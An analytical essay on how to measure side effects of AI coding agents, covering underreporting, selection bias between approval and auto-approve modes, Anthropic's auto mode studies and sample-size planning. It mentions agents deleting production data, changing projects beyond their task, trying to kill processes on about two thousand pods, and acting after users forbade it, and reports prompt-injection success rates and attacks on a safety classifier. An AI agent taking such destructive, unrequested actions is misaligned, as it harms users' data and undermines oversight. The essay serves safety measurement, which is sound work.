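The 94% figure comes from drug research and isn't an estimate for agents. Drug researchers can calculate reporting rates because they have a denominator, such as the number of doses sold. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán et al., 2022) compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively followed patients. The same comparison for agents would need the number of sessions and a thorough search of a sample of them, and only the vendors have both.

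Unlike agent users, doctors have training, a designated place to send reports and sometimes a legal duty to report, which suggests that agent users report even less. A medicine also stays the same for years, while an agent may get a new model, a new default setting and new safeguards within months, so an estimate of underreporting would soon be out of date.

Other differences could make the records of harm better for agents than for medicines, if vendors chose to look for it. A patient's symptom can have many causes, but a session log may contain the exact command that deleted a folder. Software could detect many losses and offer to file a report. A vendor with stored transcripts could also search them for harm much more cheaply than a hospital can monitor its patients.

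### Estimating what two lists miss

The overlap between two lists of the same kind of event can help estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations this way by marking and releasing some fish, then checking how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose one list has *a* cases, a second has *b*, and *m* cases are on both. If the second list is a fair sample of all the cases, the share of it that also appears on the first list (*m*/*b*) should be about the share of all cases that the first list caught. The total is then about *ab*/*m*. Chapman's version of the formula works better with small numbers and still gives an answer when the lists share nothing:

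total ≈ (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

If two lists of 60 and 40 cases share 12, the estimated total is 61 × 41 / 13 − 1, or about 191. The lists contain 88 different cases, so about 103 are missing from both. The overlap is small, so the estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about 117 to 265 for the total.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Collections that share press sources violate this assumption. If the same two lists shared 30 cases, they would contain 70 different cases and the formula would give a total of about 80, so they would appear to have missed only about ten. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a bad pair because they share press sources.

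The estimate can still be far too low when the lists don't copy each other, because a dramatic case is more likely to reach any list. If 50 dramatic accidents each had a 60% chance of getting onto each of two lists, and 1,000 minor ones each had a 1% chance, each list would contain about 40 cases and the two would share about 18. The formula would give a total of 87, when the true number is 1,050.

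The estimate can also be too high. A user who complains on Cursor's forum may see no reason to file a GitHub issue as well, so lists from those two places could overlap very little even if both are fairly complete. A researcher may also fail to recognize that two reports describe the same accident. Missing three of the 12 shared cases this way would raise the estimate from 191 to 249.

More incident lists and finer categories help in estimating unrecorded harm. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) divides incidents into groups, notes which of several reporting systems recorded each one, and estimates how many incidents none of them recorded and how many people died in those incidents. Researchers who study agents could similarly group accidents by severity and estimate how much data was lost as well as how many losses occurred.

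If every list depends on users' complaints, harm that nobody noticed cannot be estimated from the overlap between lists, because it could not appear on any of them. A vendor could instead search a random sample of transcripts for harms and check how many had also led to a complaint. The studies in Hazell and Shakir's review made this comparison for drugs. It would measure the combined chance that a harm is noticed and reported.

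### Reports of harm that didn't happen

The formula at the start does not account for false and repeated records, which add to the total. Users sometimes blame the agent for their own mistakes. A developer who runs a cleanup command in one window while an agent works in another may not know whether the command or the agent deleted a folder. The agent's own account may not resolve the question, as the Replit case showed.

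Collectors can also count the same incident more than once when one person posts in several places, or when a user and an employer describe the same loss in different words. Some stories may be made up for attention or to promote a product. This is hard to rule out when posts are anonymous, and people have more to gain from inventing dramatic stories.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of harms in public databases as a hard lower bound, although false reports could inflate it. False reports probably distort the total much less than missing ones do. If a tenth of the 547 GitHub incidents were wrong, the count would fall to about 492. If incidents were reported at a rate like the one in the median drug study, the true number would be 17 times the count.

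The balance is different for rare and severe cases. Two or three false reports in a list of eleven would change the result considerably, although whoever compiles the list could ask for the logs in all eleven cases.

### Asking users directly

A survey can reach people who noticed a loss and never wrote about it. The week Crane's account of PocketOS was spreading, the programmer Herb Sutter asked readers of his blog, in *Poll*, whether they had seen AI agents do harm. The post listed escapes from a sandbox, actions taken after the user had forbidden them, deleted production data, other outages and very insecure code. The poll was anonymous, which should have reduced embarrassment and worries about confidentiality.

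The poll couldn't show how common harm is, whatever its results. Anyone who came across the post could vote, and people with a bad experience had more reason to. If 5% of readers had seen an agent do harm and they were five times as likely as other readers to vote, 21% of the votes would report harm. Sutter had also just explained why he doesn't trust agents with his credentials and linked to Crane's post. This may have attracted readers who felt the same way.

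He also asked people to count harm they had heard about directly from someone who saw it, so one accident can produce many votes. If one developer in a hundred had seen an agent delete production data, and each developer would hear about it from any of 20 colleagues who had seen it, about 19% could truthfully say yes. The poll also lists insecure code alongside side effects, sets no time limit, and doesn't ask how much people use agents.

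A more useful survey would start with a random sample of active users, which a vendor could draw from its accounts. It would cover only the respondent's own sessions in the past month and ask what the agent damaged, how long recovery took and whether the respondent told anyone. The Finnish survey of health professionals asked about reporting, and 38% of its 132 respondents said they hadn't always reported reactions they knew about. Researchers could use similar answers from agent users to estimate the chance that harm is reported.

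The timing of the questions would matter too. The developer would have said that nothing was wrong right after the agent fixed the failing test, but might have answered differently a week later, when another program failed to start.

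## How users who grant more autonomy differ

Even if a vendor knew about every side effect in every session, comparing users who approve each action with users who let actions run freely wouldn't show the effect of turning off approval prompts. The two groups also differ in what they know, what they work on and how well they protect their files. Some of these differences make autonomy look safer than it is, and others make it look more dangerous.

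In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked developers how they decide what to permit. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so the percentages don't represent developers in general. People also describe their own habits favorably. Nearly half said they read permission requests carefully, yet few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. The survey is better evidence of which considerations matter to developers than of how often they act on them.

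### Practice projects and production projects

Some agent sessions take place in practice projects, such as tutorials and weekend experiments, where there is little to lose. Others take place in production projects, where customers depend on the software and data. In this invented example, auto-approve doubles the rate of serious side effects in both:

| | Users who approve actions | Users who auto-approve |
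|---|---|---|
| Harms per 10,000 practice sessions | 1 | 2 |
| Harms per 10,000 production sessions | 10 | 20 |
| Share of sessions in practice projects | 40% | 90% |
| Harms per 10,000 sessions overall | 6.4 | 3.8 |

The overall harm rate for users who auto-approve is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 3.8. For the others it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10, or 6.4. Auto-approve doubles the harm rate in every kind of session, yet the people who use it have about 40% fewer harms per session. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

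Milder sorting could still hide the danger. The two overall rates would be equal if users who auto-approve did about 76% of their sessions in practice projects. Sorting in the opposite direction would exaggerate the danger. If the two groups swapped their shares of practice sessions, the overall rates would be 12.8 for auto-approve and 1.9 for manual approval, making a twofold effect look almost sevenfold.

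Developers say they give agents more autonomy on less risky work, which would make autonomy look safer than it is. In the survey, 70.1% said they oversee the agent more closely when the work is important or risky, and 30.8% said they are more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. One interviewee was comfortable letting the agent run with little monitoring when it was writing unit tests inside a single working directory. When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default, it still recommended that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Users who follow that advice do some of the most dangerous work outside auto mode.

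Companies use auto mode for work that reaches customers, but they may add a check before it does. An Adobe team uses it to build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and the team's engineers review the finished changes. If a mistake in one of those pages never reaches a customer, that is partly because of the review.

Comparing each user only with themselves would remove differences in skill between users, but the sessions could still differ in how sensitive the work is. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all of his own coding. When Claude Code reviews another person's code on his behalf, he goes back to checking each step because the work affects other teams.

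### Backups and isolation

Users who are tired of prompts have two ways to avoid them, according to Anthropic's post on the design of auto mode. They can put the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but takes effort to maintain, or they can switch off the permission checks. Both choices produce sessions with few prompts, so a researcher who counts only prompts would group some of the best-protected users with some of the least protected.

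In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% said so when its access had clear limits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers about granting agents more autonomy. Reliable work was the most common theme (66% of responses), but 59% asked for an agent that is bounded, observable or reversible. If developers act on these preferences, those who grant the most autonomy will tend to be those whom an accident would harm least.

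Suppose auto-approve doubles harm for a user with a given setup, and a sandbox prevents 90% of serious harm. If 60% of users who auto-approve have a sandbox and 20% of the others do, the apparent increase in harm is only about 12%:

(2 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1)) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 1.12

It is unclear how many people use a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey of 68 coding-agent users in which fewer than 40% did. Prasakis recruited respondents from his professional network, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech, and he treats the results as anecdotal. If the real figure is near that, sandboxing is common enough to distort a comparison that ignores it.

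Backups can let users restore a deleted folder in minutes, though they don't stop an agent from deleting it. One of the interviewees relied on backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable. If users who auto-approve are more likely to have backups, their accidents will look less severe and appear in public records less often.

Whether to adjust for these protections depends on the question. A company that plans to introduce auto-approve with a sandbox can reasonably look at results from existing users of both, but a developer who wants to switch off the prompts on an unprotected laptop can't rely on those results.

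### Tolerance of risk

Some people give the agent more freedom because they are willing to accept a loss. One of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed sometimes just hopes that the agent does the right thing. Another said that with three hours to deliver something, they would have the agent generate it, test that it worked and ship it without reading anything. Such users may also neglect their backups. Any resulting damage would make autonomy look more dangerous than it is for someone who takes precautions.

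People may also grant several kinds of freedom at once. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. If a user who does this has also switched off the prompts, comparing permission modes will make the missing prompts look responsible for all of the resulting damage. Restricting the agent to one folder might have prevented it just as well.

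Careless users can also make autonomy look safer, at least in records that depend on complaints, because someone who doesn't read the agent's changes is less likely to notice what it broke. Their net effect on an incident collection could be to make autonomy look either safer or more dangerous. A vendor could avoid most of this problem by searching a random sample of transcripts.

Some users who keep the prompts don't review requests carefully. In the survey, 20.6% said they approve requests by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. If many people in the manual group barely review anything, the difference in harm between the two modes will be small, and autonomy will look about as safe as careful review even if careful review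 would prevent a great deal of harm.

### Experience and expertise

Users with more Claude Code sessions auto-approve more often. If practice also teaches them to give clearer instructions and recognize trouble sooner, their skill will make autonomy look safer than it would be for a beginner. But practice can also make people complacent. Of those surveyed, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said "I stopped caring" because the agent kept asking for similar permissions.

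Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from about 235,000 people, rated how well users knew the subject of their task, not how well they knew the tool. A model read each transcript and placed the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert at that task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. The model based its ratings on how precisely the user framed requests, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way round.

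Anthropic used other classifiers to assess whether the user had achieved their goal. The strictest measure, verified success, also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work or explicit confirmation from the user. A session "hit trouble" if the transcript clearly showed a problem, such as an error, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and the agent had written no code.

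| | Novices | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users. To calculate these rates, Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group, so experts choosing easier or more familiar kinds of work can't explain the whole difference.

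One weakness of the ratings is that expertise and success are both judged from the same transcript. A user may look like a novice partly because the session is going badly and the agent keeps correcting them. A user who tells the agent to run the tests will look more expert, and the passing tests will also count as verification of success. This testing problem can't explain the whole gap, because experts also did better on partial success, which doesn't require verification, but the first problem could still inflate it.

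The study didn't measure side effects, so it doesn't show that experts can safely give agents more freedom. The session in which the agent fixed the failing test and deleted a neighboring data folder would probably count as a verified success, since the test passed. Experts' messages also set off about 2.4 times as many actions as novices' messages did, so if every action carried the same risk, experts would cause about 2.4 times as much harm per message. To match novices, they would have to lower the risk of each action by about 58%. They may well do so by giving better instructions and catching mistakes earlier, but nobody has measured it.

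SWE-chat leaves out work that developers abandon, and novices abandon troubled sessions far more often than other users, so its logs probably contain too few of novices' failures. A study of autonomy based on these logs would therefore mostly cover users who knew how to recover when something went wrong.

Users' work also changed during the study. From October 2025 to April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software grew from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in deploying, configuring and running software are more likely to affect outside systems. Users gained experience as this shift took place, so if experienced users have more accidents, the cause could be the change in their work rather than the freedom they have learned to give the agent.

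### How a curve can rise when nobody changes

The February study shows auto-approve becoming more common as users accumulate sessions. Anthropic calls the shift gradual and says this suggests that trust builds steadily, but the same pattern could appear even if no user became more trusting.

The share of sessions with auto-approve can rise even if no user changes their behavior. For example, 100 new users might include 20 who always auto-approve and 80 who never do. If eight of the first group and 12 of the second are still using the product at the 750th session, the share has doubled from 20% to 40%, about the same increase that Anthropic observed. The rise would also be gradual. If each group left at a steady rate, the share would be about 29% at the halfway point.

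Anthropic could test this by taking only the users who reached 750 sessions and checking what they did in their first 50. In the example, 40% of them would have auto-approved from the start. If the real figure were close to 20%, most of the increase would have come from people changing their habits. Some developers told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful, so the increase probably comes partly from changed habits and partly from differences between the users who stayed and those who left.

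Dropout affects measurements of harm even more, because an accident gives users a good reason to stop auto-approving. Suppose 1,000 people auto-approve. Half have a risky setup, with a 20% chance of a serious loss in every 100 sessions, and half have a safer one, with a 2% chance. Anyone who suffers a loss stops auto-approving. At first, the average risk over the next 100 sessions is 11%. After 500 sessions, about 164 people remain with the risky setup and 452 with the safer one, and the average risk has fallen to about 7%. Long-term users would appear to have learned to use auto-approve more safely, although nobody's risk had changed.

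A newcomer who copies those long-term users' settings but lacks their backups or does different work could be taking a much larger risk than one would infer from the figures.

### Harm per session, action or completed task

Users who grant more autonomy also get more done per session. In Anthropic's expertise study, the agent took about 8 actions per turn when the user made more than 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do. Counting harm per session therefore overstates how much autonomy adds to the risk of each action.

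Another invented example shows how much the denominator matters:

| | Manual approval | Auto-approve |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actions | 400,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Completed tasks | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Harms | 10 | 20 |
| Harms per 10,000 sessions | 10 | 20 |
| Harms per million actions | 25 | 16.7 |
| Harms per 10,000 completed tasks | 12.5 | 16.7 |

Auto-approve is twice as dangerous per session and a third more dangerous per completed task, but a third safer per action. A vendor or a critic could therefore choose an accurate figure that suited them.

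Harm per session is the easiest rate to calculate but the hardest to interpret, because it depends on how developers divide their work into sessions. If one developer keeps a session open all day and another starts a new one for each request, the first will have a much higher rate even if both do the same work and have the same accidents.

Harm per action is useful for judging an agent's reliability at each step, but an agent that reads 50 unnecessary files adds 50 nearly harmless actions to the denominator and appears safer. Counting only actions that change something would help. Dividing by actions also treats one long session as equivalent to many short ones. If the agent is more likely to forget a rule late in a session, as some GitHub complaints suggest, the risk per action could be higher in longer sessions, and a single average would hide that.

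Most users want to know how much risk they are taking to get a piece of work done, and harm per completed task comes closest to measuring that. The count has to include harm from failed attempts, since users bear that too. Expertise lowers this rate even if it prevents no accidents. If novices and experts had the same number of harms per session, novices would have about twice as many per verified success, because they succeed about half as often.

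Researchers also have to decide what counts as a task. Jellyfish Research compared the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns with the shortest 90%. The longest turns each produced about 20 times as many commits but only about 11 times as many merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepts). If they also caused 15 times as much harm, they would cause about a quarter less harm per commit but about a third more per merged pull request.

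Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If their total harm were the same as everyone else's, their harm per pull request would be 20% lower. But the developers who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive, and some may divide their work into smaller pieces.

### The flagged sessions

Selection could also affect Anthropic's comparison of serious harm under manual approval and auto mode. The sessions that its safety pipeline flagged come from May and June 2026, and only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis.

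A model graded each session again on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The 6.3% for manual approval and the 2.4% for auto mode include only unrequested harm with a severity of 7 or more.

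Different flagging rates could produce these percentages even if the two modes were equally harmful. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 24 seriously harmful ones in each. If it flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the seriously harmful share would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, only because it flagged 619 more harmless sessions in auto mode.

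Other flagging rates would give different results:

| How often auto mode sessions are flagged, relative to manual ones | Detected harm per auto mode session, relative to manual |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 0.19 |
| Equally often | 0.38 |
| 2.6 times as often | 1.0 |
| Five times as often | 1.9 |

A flagging rate 2.6 times as high is plausible. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, each session has more chances to trigger a flag. But auto mode also blocks some dangerous actions before they run, which could reduce the number of flags, and either effect could be larger.

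Differences in the type of project could also produce the gap. Auto mode was still a research preview in May and June, so many of its users were presumably experimenting, and they may have used it on less important work. Damage that scores 7 or more mostly happens to production systems. If production work made up 63% of flagged manual sessions but 24% of flagged auto mode sessions, and serious unrequested harm occurred in 10% of those production sessions under either mode and in no other sessions, the overall percentages would again be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested, which makes this explanation less likely, provided the results at the lower levels include plenty of damage outside production.

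It is harder to tell whether the difference is due to chance, because Anthropic didn't publish the counts. If each group had 24 harmful sessions, as in the example above, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But five harmful sessions out of 79 and two out of 83 would also give 6.3% and 2.4%, and with counts that small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic's reading, that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval, may still be right. The classifier checks consequential actions throughout a session, while people get tired, and the test with paid participants also supports this reading. Many users in manual mode have also exempted most commands from review with broad allow rules, which auto mode suspends. Willison is convinced that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. If the pipeline flagged both kinds of session equally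 often, auto mode would have 62% less detected harm per session, and its advantage per action would be even larger if its sessions were longer. The comparison is modest evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval as people actually practice it. Anthropic published no harm rate for bypassPermissions, so the comparison doesn't cover that setting.

Anthropic could answer the main objection by publishing the total number of sessions from these accounts in each mode, along with how many were flagged and how many involved serious unrequested harm. Those figures would give the rate of detected harm per session. Counts of actions and completed tasks would allow the other comparisons, and separating production work from other work would show how much of the gap comes from the kind of project.

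Measuring the harm in unflagged sessions would take more work, because a model would have to grade a very large random sample from each permission mode in the same way. If one unflagged session in 10,000 contained serious harm, a sample of 30,000 would include only about three such sessions. Outside researchers could do this through a program like Anthropic's spring pilot, since comparing permission modes requires only totals.

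## What the evidence cannot show about causes

Readers of accounts of agents' accidents tend to conclude that the user should have supervised the agent more closely, that a newer model would have avoided the mistake, or that a person doing the work would have avoided it. Each conclusion is a claim about what would have happened under different conditions, and each needs its own comparison.

| Question | Comparison it needs | What logs and reports usually contain |
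|---|---|---|
| Does less supervision raise harm? | Similar users doing similar work with the same agent, where chance decides who approves actions | Users who chose their own setting |
| Does a newer model cause less harm than an older one? | Both models handling the same requests, in the same product with the same permissions | One model per request, in a product that changed along with it |
| Does an agent cause more harm than a person doing the same work? | People and agents doing the same tasks, with an equally thorough search for damage | Only work that involved an agent |

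If a vendor assigned permission modes to new accounts at random, careful users and risky projects would be spread about evenly across the groups. Any difference in harm too large to be chance would then be due to the modes. To compare models, a vendor could send each request to one of two versions at random, or run both on copies of the same project. Falling complaint rates in the shared logs can't replace these experiments, because users, tasks and tools changed along with the models.

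The model named in a log may not have done all the work. According to Anthropic's release notes, a helper agent that Claude Code uses to explore projects ran on the small Haiku model until July 2026. In auto mode, a second model controls which actions run, and Anthropic changed that model in July too. Harm could therefore have fallen that month even for users who kept the same main model.

Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, tested the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode before and after an update, using attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Both versions faced the same attacks, so a change in users or tasks can't explain the improvement. But the attacks were synthetic and deliberately malicious, so the result can't be used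 to estimate how many ordinary accidents the update prevented.

### One accident, several causes

A complete record of an accident may still not single out one cause. Suppose the developer with the failing test had auto-approve on and no backup. The model wrote a path one folder too high, and the product ran the script without checking which files it would delete. The permission setting let the script run unreviewed, and the infrastructure kept the only copy of the data where the script could delete it. If a better model, a better product, a careful reviewer or a backup would alone have saved the data, each of the four failures was a necessary cause. The PocketOS deletion was similar, since a narrower token or a delay in the hosting company's API would probably have saved the database whatever the agent did.

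The shares of accidents blamed on each cause therefore don't have to add up to 100%. If a hundred accidents all had these four causes, a vendor could truthfully blame the permission setting for all of them, and users could just as truthfully blame the model.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions ran without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. At least six reports involved both problems, since the two counts add up to 111. Even the approval of an uninformative prompt has more than one cause, because the user might have refused if the product had listed the affected files.

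The paper's counts don't show whether auto-approve raises the risk of an accident. Testing that would require comparing the reports with a sample of accident-free sessions from the same products and months. Auto-approve contributed to 28% of the reported accidents, while 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with nearly all checks off, according to Anthropic's August figures. If both figures described the same users, auto-approve would be only about 1.1 times as common in accidents as in ordinary sessions. But the figures come from different collections and periods, and users who had switched off the prompts may be less willing to report a loss.

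The effect of one cause also depends on the others. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on several models. The tests measured attacks rather than side effects, but they varied both the model and the permission setting, which is rarely possible with ordinary logs.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Checks off | Automatic review on |
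|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |

Automatic review reduced successful attacks by about 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by almost nothing for the Claude models, because almost no attacks on them succeeded even without review. The difference in results can't be attributed to the models alone, because each company's model ran in that company's own product.

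The causes of side effects probably interact in the same way. If a new model cut wrong deletions from 20 to 10 per 100,000 sessions, it would prevent ten permanent losses among users without backups, but only the equivalent of one among users whose backups recover nine files out of ten.

It is also hard to know what a safeguard prevented. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. This is good evidence that the check worked, but an engineer asked to approve the same commands might also have refused them.

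### What the paid testers' study compared

Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers addresses this problem because it tested people and an automated check, auto mode, on the same dangerous commands. Anthropic planted these commands in the testers' permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of them, while auto mode stopped 89% (937). The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior, and no dangerous command would have run even if they had approved it.

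Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six commands that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers in this table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode and the testers judged the same commands, so differences between commands can't explain the result, and a split of 800 to six is far beyond chance. The study also suggests that adding a person to auto mode would help very little if the person behaved like these testers. Auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too. Willison points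 out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

Planting the commands made a small study possible. If a dangerous command came up naturally once in 2,000 sessions, 1,053 testers would probably have encountered one or none between them. In the study, every tester faced exactly one, and nobody could avoid it by choosing safer work.

Randomly choosing when in the session the command appears would also help explain why the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Among testers who would all reach a fiftieth prompt, those who saw the command early and those who saw it late would start out alike, so we could attribute the fall to the prompts in between.

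Anthropic says only that the command appeared "partway" through. The late group may have contained more people who click quickly, since they may see more prompts. Suppose careful testers refuse half of dangerous commands and hurried ones refuse 2%. If careful testers made up 31% of the early group and 6% of the late group, the refusal rates would be about 17% and 5% even if nobody got tired. That would be a large difference in the makeup of the groups, so fatigue probably explains at least part of the fall. The later commands were probably no harder to recognize, since auto mode's success rate stayed flat.

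#### Working on someone else's project

The testers had nothing of their own at risk and may not have known which folders mattered, so developers working on their own code might do better. But the testers knew they were in an evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual, while many developers have approved thousands of prompts and may have stopped reading them. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

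A planted command can also be easier for both the classifier and the testers to recognize than a real mistake, because it may have nothing to do with the task. A real mistake usually arises from the task, like a cleanup script that is correct except for its path. The classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test, but that test had only 52 cases, so the difference from 11% could be chance.

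The share of dangerous commands stopped isn't enough to judge a reviewer, because a reviewer that refused every command would stop all the dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused ordinary commands in these sessions.

The study also didn't assign any testers to work in auto mode, so it compares two reviewers of the same command rather than two ways of working. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which could lead it to attempt more dangerous commands.

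In the study, the testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, so the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many under auto mode before more got through than with the testers. For a developer who stops 80% of dangerous commands, about 1.8 times as many attempts would be enough. The study is therefore strong evidence that auto mode reviews commands better than inattentive people do, but weaker evidence that a careful developer should switch to it.

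### The default change as a natural experiment

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became Claude Code's default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This change could provide evidence from real projects as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's behavior much as an experimenter would.

Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API or a cloud platform still had to opt in. Users who had pinned another mode kept it, though some who had set a default themselves were asked once whether to switch. Anthropic could compare serious harm on the affected plans before and after the change, counting sessions in every mode, because counting only auto mode sessions would bring back the problem of users choosing their own setting.

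In this invented example, the share of sessions in auto mode rises from 30% to 80%, and serious harm falls from 20 to 15 per 100,000 sessions. If the change in mode caused the whole fall, the half of sessions that switched must account for it:

effect per switched session = change in harm rate / change in use = (15 − 20) / (0.80 − 0.30) = −10 per 100,000

This estimate applies only to people who follow the default, not to those who had already chosen auto mode or who kept a different setting.

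The estimate is also an average over people who switched from different settings. Suppose 40 of the 50 percentage points came from manual approval and 10 from bypassPermissions, perhaps because users accepted the offer to switch. If switching to auto mode from bypassPermissions prevented 50 harms per 100,000 sessions and switching from manual approval prevented none, total harm would again fall by 5 per 100,000. The estimate would still be −10, even though auto mode was no safer than manual approval.

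#### Using Enterprise as a comparison

Harm might have fallen in those weeks anyway, and sessions on Enterprise plans could help measure by how much. Suppose serious harm on those plans fell from 12 to 10 per 100,000 sessions while their use of auto mode stayed the same. Subtracting that fall of 2 from the fall of 5 on the other plans would leave 3, and the estimated effect would shrink to −6 per 100,000 switched sessions.

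This method allows the two kinds of plan to have different levels of harm, but it makes the strong assumption that those levels would have changed by the same amount without the new default. Enterprise developers may do different work, and their administrators control which models and settings they can use. Administrators could also make auto mode the default themselves.

Anthropic was also changing the product quickly:

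| Date in 2026 | Change | Problem for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Anthropic announces the new default and stops charging for the classifier on the affected plans | Use may rise before 14 August |
| 13 August | Most helper agents in interactive sessions start running in the background by default | Users may supervise less in any mode |
| 17 August | Sessions start resuming automatically when a usage limit resets | Unattended work may last longer |
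| 19 August | Updated classifier settings reach the outside cloud platforms | Auto mode changes for users in the comparison group |
| 26 August | Some permission prompts offer a one-keystroke switch to auto mode | Use may rise in the comparison group |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 arrives, and Opus replaces Sonnet as the default on Pro and Team Standard | The kind of model changes on some plans but not others |
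| 28 September | Interactive sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan | The Enterprise comparison ends |

The comparison therefore lasted about six weeks. The change on 22 September is a particular problem because Max, Team Premium and Enterprise already used Opus by default. If harm on Pro decreased afterwards, the new permission mode and the stronger model could each explain it. An analyst could end the comparison on 21 September or use only Max and Team Premium as the affected plans.

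The switch also didn't reach every session. Older versions of Claude Code still started in manual mode, and Anthropic's *Changelog* describes a bug that made the first session on a fresh installation start in manual mode too, until version 2.1.251. Newcomers' first sessions, which may be unusually risky, therefore often didn't start in the new default mode. The formula can allow for incomplete use, but the estimate wouldn't cover people the switch didn't reach.

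A small comparison group remains after 28 September. Organizations that have Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. Their work may be too different from other companies' for them to represent Enterprise customers in general.

Changes in detection could hide a real effect. In the invented example, if Anthropic detected 60% of serious harms before the switch and 80% afterwards, it would record 12 harms per 100,000 sessions both times, even though real harm had fallen by a quarter. Detection could easily improve like this if Anthropic used the classifier's verdicts to find harmful sessions, because manual sessions have none.

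Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after analysis of the switch. Anthropic could do one from its own records, using weekly figures for each plan on the number of sessions, the use of each mode and the harms found. A better test would be to introduce the next default gradually, choosing at random which accounts get it first. Anthropic already introduces some changes gradually, including a version of auto mode's check that runs on its servers.

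### How many sessions a test needs

Serious side effects are rare, so even a perfectly designed experiment needs many sessions. Suppose harm occurs in one session in 2,000 under one setting and one in 4,000 under another. A standard formula gives the number of sessions needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, 0.0005 and 0.00025. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the settings were equally safe, the test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula gives about 94,000 sessions in each group, with about 47 harms expected in one and 24 in the other.

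Smaller differences and rarer harms need far more:

| Harm rate under one setting | Harm rate under the other | Sessions in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 94,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,667 | 440,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 940,000 |

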